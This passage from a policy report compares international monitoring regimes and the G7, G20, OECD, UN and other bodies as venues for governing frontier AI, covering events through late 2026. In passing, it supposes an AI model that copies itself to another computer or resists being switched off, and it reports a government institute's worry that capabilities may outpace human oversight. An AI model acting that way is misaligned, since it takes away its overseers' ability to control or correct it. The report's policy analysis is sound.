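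Banks tend to treat listed countries as riskier, so being listed can be expensive. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. Governments therefore have a strong reason to pass the laws the FATF wants, though not necessarily to use them. The FATF reported in 2022 that 76 percent of countries had satisfactory laws and rules, up from 36 percent in 2012, but that many were still poor at getting results. It had started rating results in 2013 because of this problem.

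The Financial Stability Board uses a milder version of peer review. Its members agree to let officials from other members examine their financial rules, either one country at a time or across many countries on a single theme. The Board publishes the findings and recommendations but cannot fine a member or force it to act. In July 2023 it issued a framework for regulating crypto-assets, and in October 2025 it published a thematic review that found significant gaps in how countries had applied the framework. Two years is a reasonable interval for a new technology, and the Board could carry out the review because it had first written down what countries should do.

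The WTO monitors a simpler promise, made by G20 leaders during the financial crisis, not to raise new trade barriers. The leaders asked the WTO and other bodies to report publicly on whether they kept it. Since 2009, WTO staff have regularly listed each G20 member's new trade measures. They collect information from governments and public sources, and ask the government concerned to confirm it.

The reports make tariffs hard to hide, but they have not stopped governments from imposing them. G20 leaders dropped their pledge against protectionism in 2018, and the United States raised tariffs steeply in 2025. But the WTO kept publishing its lists after the pledge was dropped, which shows that a monitor with its own staff and routine can continue after the leaders who asked for it change their minds.

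| System | What it checks | Who gathers the evidence | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 and G20 Research Groups | A sample of summit promises | Volunteers, from public sources | A low published score |
| FATF | 40 recommendations and 11 results | Officials from other countries, who visit | Poor published ratings and, in serious cases, a place on a list that banks watch |
| Financial Stability Board | Agreed financial standards and reforms | Officials from other members, with the Board's staff | Published recommendations |
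| WTO reports to the G20 | New trade measures | WTO staff, who ask governments to confirm | An entry in a public report |

### What AI promises would need

The three official systems all began with something definite to check, which AI commitments usually lack. G7 leaders could, for example, promise that by the end of 2027 each member will have a public body with the legal power to test a frontier model before its release. Officials from Canada and Japan could then visit London, read the relevant law, and ask how many models the British institute had tested and whether any developer had refused. Most members would not meet this commitment today. That is a good reason to make it, but probably also why nobody has.

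Finding staff would be less of a problem, because the OECD could organise the reviews and the international network of government testing bodies has people who could judge the quality of an institute's tests. These organisations would need a mandate to assess governments, a regular timetable and permission to publish results by country. Evaluators would also need access to confidential material, since a country could have an impressive law but an institute that never gets to test unreleased models.

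Attaching a penalty would be much harder. The FATF's lists work because banks everywhere have to decide how risky a country is, and a listed country needs those banks. Governments face no similar market pressure over weak oversight of AI. Other countries could refuse to buy models from a badly rated country, but if the United States were rated badly, they would be giving up the access to American models that they spent June 2026 trying to regain.

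Even the FATF has had limited success with the United States. In 2016 its evaluators rated the country non-compliant on company ownership because criminals could easily hide behind anonymous American companies. Congress passed a law in January 2021 requiring most small companies to report their owners, but the Treasury exempted all domestic companies in March 2025.

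## Membership, rotating presidencies and the choice of institution

The Financial Action Task Force began as a small group of mostly rich countries, and more than 200 jurisdictions have since committed to its recommendations. People who want a few democracies to write the first international rules for AI hope those rules will spread the same way. Others think such rules will be unfair, or will fail, unless every country has a say from the start. Membership affects all five jobs, and so does whether each new chair continues the previous chair's work.

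The G20 includes China and the G7 does not, but most countries have no seat of their own in either. The G20 has only 19 member countries, though about half of the UN's 193 members are represented there, either directly or through the European Union or the African Union.

### The argument for small clubs

The argument starts from the claim that a few governments control the technology. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, wrote that G7 countries were "largely in control of the AI value chain". Figures on computing power support this only for the United States. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, cite an estimate by the UN's scientific panel that the United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and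 China 15 percent. All other countries share the remaining 10 percent, so the other six G7 members together would bring less computing power to a club than China would.

If computing power decided membership, the best group would have two members, the United States and China. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose something close to this. American and Chinese officials would exchange technical practices on cybersecurity, weapons misuse and unreliable systems, without negotiating a deal. They would not discuss export controls, open-source policy or access to American models. MacCarthy and Schonander also want each delegation to include both senior officials and technical experts, because a similar meeting in Geneva in 2024 stalled.

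Club members also have to trust one another with secrets. Shamir and Khullar argued that G7 countries could share intelligence on AI-enabled attacks and develop export controls together because they already cooperate on security. A year later, the US government cut off all foreigners, including allies, from Anthropic's newest models. The Five Eyes warning that same month is some evidence of trust among allies, but Washington seems less willing to trust them with more powerful models.

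The next premise is that smaller groups of governments agree more easily. If each member independently has a 95 percent chance of accepting a given sentence, the chance that all of them accept it is 0.95 raised to the power of the number of members.

| Members | Chance that all accept |
|---|---|
| 8 (the G7 with the EU) | 66 percent |
| 21 (the G20 with the EU and the African Union) | 34 percent |
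| 193 (the UN) | About 1 in 20,000 |

Real governments trade concessions, so these odds are too pessimistic. The General Assembly can also decide by vote, as it did when it approved the scientific panel's members over American opposition. A smaller group helps only if it leaves out the governments most likely to object. The United States, the firmest objector to new AI oversight bodies in 2026, belongs to the G7, the G20 and the UN.

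Finally, the club's supporters expect outsiders to follow its rules. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind appear to assume this. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that they called for an American-led coalition to set rules and standards. US-led groups do attract members. In June, ten new partners, including Germany and the EU, joined Pax Silica, which covers supply chains for chips and AI, bringing it to 24 signatories. But Tanner and colleagues summarise a closed discussion at Brookings in July, where speakers said that many of those signatories wanted reassurance about access to American models, and that several firms were turning to Chinese ones. A country that can download a capable Chinese model has less reason to accept the club's terms.

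### The argument for universal bodies

The case for including every country begins with the premise that it is only fair for people whose jobs, elections and power grids AI will affect to have a say in its rules, whether or not their country owns a supercomputer. UN Secretary-General António Guterres takes this view, as did South Africa when it chaired the G20. The premise is hard to refute, but it supports giving every country a say more clearly than it supports letting each one block decisions.

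A more practical premise is that rules will not work if an important developer stays outside them. Chinese officials press this point, and they have an obvious interest in it because China has no seat in the G7 but can expect support from many developing countries at the UN. They are still right that a safety rule for Californian companies does nothing about a dangerous model released in Hangzhou. That is a reason to include China, but the G20 already does, so there is no need to wait for agreement among 193 governments.

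Critics of clubs add that forming one club prompts rivals to form another. Several people at the Brookings discussion feared that Pax Silica and China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization would together entrench two blocs. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the organisation in July 2025, five months before Pax Silica was launched, so the proposal was not a response to that launch. Each government probably wanted its own club anyway.

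The best evidence against relying on a universal body for frontier safety comes from the UN's own consultations. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before the Global Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, computing and institutions) first, while most of the other groups put safety first. A government with no AI specialists in its civil service can reasonably ask for some, but a body that follows its member governments' wishes would spend most of its time on capacity-building.

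The two arguments partly concern different tasks. If a testing body finds that a model can break into a common type of banking software, it should tell only a few trusted agencies until the software company has a fix, because every extra recipient makes a leak more likely. A definition of "AI incident", however, becomes more useful with every country that adopts it.

### South Africa's task force, 2025

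South Africa set up a G20 task force on AI, data governance and innovation for sustainable development. The resulting G20 document, *AI Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation* (2025), came out in Cape Town on 30 September 2025. It is a chair's statement, so it expresses only the South African government's intentions.

South Africa's G20 presidency wanted AI to be fair, inclusive, safe, secure, trustworthy, responsible, ethical and sustainable. It discussed the subjects that matter most to countries that import AI, such as local-language data, computing power and training for civil servants, but not how to test a frontier model or what to do if people lose control of one. On deepfakes, "some G20 members" had attended a workshop and considered how companies could label synthetic content.

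They also started two practical projects. The AI for Africa Initiative, developed with the African Union, is a voluntary platform meant to improve African countries' access to computing power, training and data. UNESCO set up a Technology Policy Assistance Facility to help governments write AI policies. Both projects have a parent organisation with staff, so they have a fair chance of continuing after the presidency ends. The task force had no such parent. Its chair closed by asking members to "proactively contribute to the international discourse", but set no date and named no successor.

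President Trump boycotted the G20's Johannesburg summit in November 2025, and the leaders who attended adopted a declaration without the United States. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Washington asked at the last minute to send a chargé d'affaires, a fairly junior diplomat, to accept the handover of the G20 presidency. President Cyril Ramaphosa considered this an insult and refused.

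G20 presidencies normally coordinate through a troika of the previous, current and next chairs. When the United States excluded South Africa from its 2026 presidency, the troika lost the member that could explain what the task force had been doing.

### The United States in the chair, 2026

France and the United States both promised to return the forums they chaired in 2026, the G7 and the G20 respectively, to their original purpose. According to the Global Summitry Project's *G20 Miami 2026, Pre-Summit Discussion*, France took this to mean cooperation and dialogue, while the Trump administration took it to mean economics and dropped other topics. The first theme of the US presidency was removing regulatory burdens. In *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, Patrick (2026) cites sources who said that Washington had hollowed out the agenda and saw the leaders' summit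 as a setting for talks between Trump and Xi Jinping.

Just before the Chapel Hill meeting opened on 1 September, the White House asked that no new AI oversight bodies be created. Stan calls the argument procedural because the Americans asked others not to create institutions that could write rules, rather than proposing rules they preferred. Canada signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety. That same week the chair of the Financial Stability Board told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability.

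The US administration was itself divided over AI policy. Curi (2026) reports in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* that the Commerce Department and the White House science office were competing for control of it. The administration was still debating whether to create a regulatory body for AI modelled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator. David Sacks opposed the idea and told the ministers by video that there was already "a thicket of laws that apply to AI". The United States was therefore giving other governments advice that it might not follow itself.

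### What ministers agreed at Chapel Hill

The *Innovation Ministerial Statement* of 2 September (G20, 2026) is milder than the campaign that preceded it. Ministers called on members to develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty, "while allowing for engagement in international discussions". The United States kept new AI institutions out of the text but did not get members to agree to a sentence against creating them.

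The statement's Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies follow a technology from the laboratory to the market:

1. Governments should advance discovery by funding basic research, attracting private investment and removing bottlenecks.
2. They should speed up commercialisation, partly through "secure real-world testing and validation".
3. They should help people adopt the technology by applying existing sector rules where appropriate. Any new regulation should concentrate on novel problems that those rules cannot address.

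Under the third of the Carolina Principles, a bank that uses AI to approve loans would answer to its usual supervisor, not to a new AI agency. The exception is wider than it looks, because in most countries no existing regulator is responsible for a model that copies itself to another computer or resists being switched off. A government could therefore cite the principles in support of a new law on frontier models.

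Ministers wanted standards that gave investors predictability and created no unnecessary obstacles to trade. They expected AI to help compare countries' standards and reduce duplicate testing. They also affirmed that consumers "will determine which AI models best meet their needs" through competition. Consumers can judge how well a chatbot writes a letter, but they cannot tell whether it would help someone make a nerve agent. The word "safety" appears once in the statement, in a list of the kinds of data AI could compare.

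Governments that want more could use two phrases. Ministers encouraged one another to promote access to "secure and trustworthy AI models", which America's allies might quote if Washington cut off their access again. They also encouraged members to "advance measurement science for AI", which could cover joint work on testing. Neither phrase is a promise, since ministers used "we will" only for commitments on public services, skills and work with the private sector.

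China joined this consensus after arguing for something rather different. According to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026), from a Chinese financial news outlet, Jiang Chenghua, the vice-minister of commerce who attended, wanted the UN to be the main channel for setting the relevant standards. He also called for open source, multilateralism and an "open, fair, non-discriminatory" global system of standards. The ministers did not mention the UN. Their text uses nearly the same three adjectives to describe market competition, though this may be a coincidence, since trade officials often use the phrase.

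The ministers at Chapel Hill kept little of South Africa's work. They acknowledged the AI Principles of 2019 and took up AI in public services, as the South Africans had, but left out the task force, the AI for Africa Initiative and the UNESCO facility. The G20's continuity on AI consists mainly of the 2019 principles, which each presidency mentions.

### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact, 2027

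Britain takes over the G20 at the leaders' summit near Miami, which Menéndez, in *Cumbre del G20 en Doral*, dates to 14 and 15 December 2026. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, had offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a global AI agreement in September, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported. On 30 November he gave the agreement a name and some content. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four elements of a Manchester Compact:

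- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public hear about them.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends such as science and medicine, and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

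Burnham saw the matter as urgent because of a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute wrote that companies were already using AI to build their next models, and that capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it was highly uncertain about this. In a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham called the four elements the start of a conversation and added that the independent experts might work inside the companies' laboratories.

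This agenda is much more demanding than the one at Chapel Hill. Its third element would introduce something close to verification, which no G7 or G20 text on AI has required. Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned Burnham, illustrated why this matters by saying that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham did not address the redaction, but said the companies themselves were worried and had told him governments needed to intervene.

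Two of the elements conflict with positions that other members have already taken. Independent checking needs a body to appoint the experts and receive their findings, and the Americans argued against new bodies throughout September. Keeping AI from bad actors conflicts with Jiang's statement at Chapel Hill that openness is part of AI's nature. If a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, it cannot choose who downloads them. Britain could weaken the fourth element to cover only closed models, but that would exclude most of the strongest Chinese ones.

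Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, lists four obstacles: American reservations, Chinese ambitions, disagreements inside the British government and a very tight timetable. Burnham admitted that he had needed persuading to give AI its own cabinet minister. Britain's first task in the G20 will be to find consensus on technical standards for developing advanced AI. The AI Security Institute is supposed to publish details for discussion before the Miami summit, which was ten days away on 4 December.

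The Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026) dates the British summit to 27 and 28 November 2027, more than 11 months after Miami. In July the UN's scientific panel estimated that the length of software task AI agents can manage was doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks agents can manage would become three to seven times as long between the two summits. Standards would last longer if they specified who must test, when, and who sees the results, because any that named particular tests would need revising before anyone signed them.

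Burnham hopes to repeat what Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair the G20, did for financial regulation after the 2008 crash. Brown acted after the banks had failed and every member had lost money, an advantage Burnham lacks. Enikos' headline refers to a "coalition of the willing", and an agreement among willing members may be the most likely result. It could still be useful, especially if it included the United States, but Britain could achieve it without the G20.

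### The G7's turn at Kananaskis

The G7's priorities can change even when its membership stays the same. Shamir and Khullar found that the governance of leading models was mostly absent from the G7 leaders' discussions at Kananaskis in June 2025, although the first companies had filed reports under the Hiroshima code only two months earlier. The leaders' statement focused on growth, prosperity and competitiveness. Its main projects were a "GovAI Grand Challenge" to speed up the use of AI in government and a roadmap to help small and medium-sized firms adopt it.

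The choice of chair does not explain the change very well. Canada also chaired the 2018 Charlevoix summit, where by Kirton's count nearly all the AI commitments dealt with risk, and Trump was the American president both times. Shamir and Khullar see Kananaskis as part of a wider turn from safety towards innovation and national competition, and note that the EU withdrew a planned law on AI liability the same year. AI had also become a huge industry since 2018, so governments had more to lose by slowing it down.

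They argued that the G7 was missing easy gains, such as joint research on testing models and coordinated disclosure by companies. Canada and Britain did agree that their AI institutes would cooperate, but the agreement was bilateral. The pattern continued at Evian in 2026. As Tanner and colleagues point out, the leaders did not mention the Hiroshima Process in any of their texts, although digital ministers had launched the new version of its reporting framework less than three weeks earlier. The OECD continued to collect reports regardless.

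On 1 January 2027 the United States takes over the G7 presidency from France and inherits several unfinished ideas, including a high-level group on frontier AI security, talks on comparing risk assessments and Canada's technology stability board. None can advance as a G7 project unless Washington gives it time. But the American position may be moving. When Burnham spoke to MPs about "guardrails", he credited the word to Trump. In 2027 the United States will chair the G7 and Britain the G20, and each will need the other's consent in both forums, which gives them a reason to bargain.

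### Institutions that could fill the gaps

The OECD already supplies much of the continuity that the G7 and G20 lack. Its staff worked on the Hiroshima Process under the Japanese, Italian, Canadian and French presidencies, and South Africa thanked it as one of the "knowledge partners" of its G20 task force. But China and India are not members, and its governing council normally decides by consensus. Permanent staff can help keep a project from being neglected, but they offer less protection against opposition. If the United States objected to the OECD publishing ratings of governments' AI oversight, OECD staff would be no freer to proceed than a G7 working group.

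The series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in November 2023 brought together the United States and China, which both signed the declaration there on the risks of frontier AI. The series also produced the safety report, the testing network and the Seoul commitments. Later hosts have changed its focus, as its names suggest. The AI Safety Summit became the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in 2026. Arab News' *Global AI governance at a crossroads* describes a widening split between the Paris and New Delhi summits, with the United States willing to coordinate voluntarily but not to accept constraints from above. The summits have even less continuity than the G7 because they have no fixed membership or rotation, and their best products survived because particular governments paid for them.

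The UN has staff, money and every country as a member, but its Global Dialogue currently has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The United States sent a senior adviser to Geneva rather than a minister. One speaker at the Brookings discussion thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions without writing new frameworks, though those institutions could ignore it. The participants agreed that any forum would do better with American engagement.

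The World AI Cooperation Organization could in time have a founding agreement and a headquarters, probably in Shanghai, both of which the G20 lacks. In July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it. Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to build their own AI capability, in contrast to an exclusive club. None of the signatories was Western and few were African, and participants at Brookings thought the organization was more about appearances than clear commitments. That judgement came from a Western think tank within a week of the signing, so it may prove too harsh. Some participants also thought China was already helping other countries more through its open models than through diplomacy.

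The organisation would matter most for AI safety if it got Chinese developers to disclose how they test their models, since the Hiroshima framework cannot reach companies in China. Nothing announced so far would require them to do so. The table below compares the organisation with the other main institutions on each of the five jobs, based on what each had done by early December 2026.

| Institution | Shared terms | Bringing experts together | Identifying disagreements | Best practice | Monitoring |
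|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | Fair: quick with new terms, but few people use its openness tiers | Fair: officials meet for years, but it has no scientists or laboratories | Fair: drafting exposes disputes to members, seldom to outsiders | Good in places: its cyber agencies wrote a usable inventory for AI | Poor: it has no staff and does not check its members |
| G20 | Fair: took the OECD's principles to China and India, without the definitions | Fair: can put questions to the Financial Stability Board | Fair: the United States and China both attend, and objections sometimes become public | Poor: each presidency starts its own projects | Poor on AI: only university volunteers keep score |
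| OECD | Good: EU law uses its definition of an AI system | Good: permanent staff and expert groups, though governments direct them | Poor: China is absent and members seek consensus | Fair: collects methods, with little evidence of which work best | Fair: publishes companies' answers without verifying them |
| AI summits | Poor: every host chooses a new theme | Good: led to the safety report and the testing network | Good: anyone can see who refuses to sign | Fair: companies promised risk thresholds at Seoul | Poor: nobody has the job of following up |
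| United Nations | Fair: the widest reach, but slow | Good on science, through its panel; it tests no models | Good: every country can speak, though summaries may omit names | Fair: helps governments that have few specialists | Poor: no mandate to check AI promises |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Too early to say: it could spread Chinese standards | Too early to say: it has published no expert work | Poor: no Western government has joined | Possible: its stated aim is to help members build capability | None announced |
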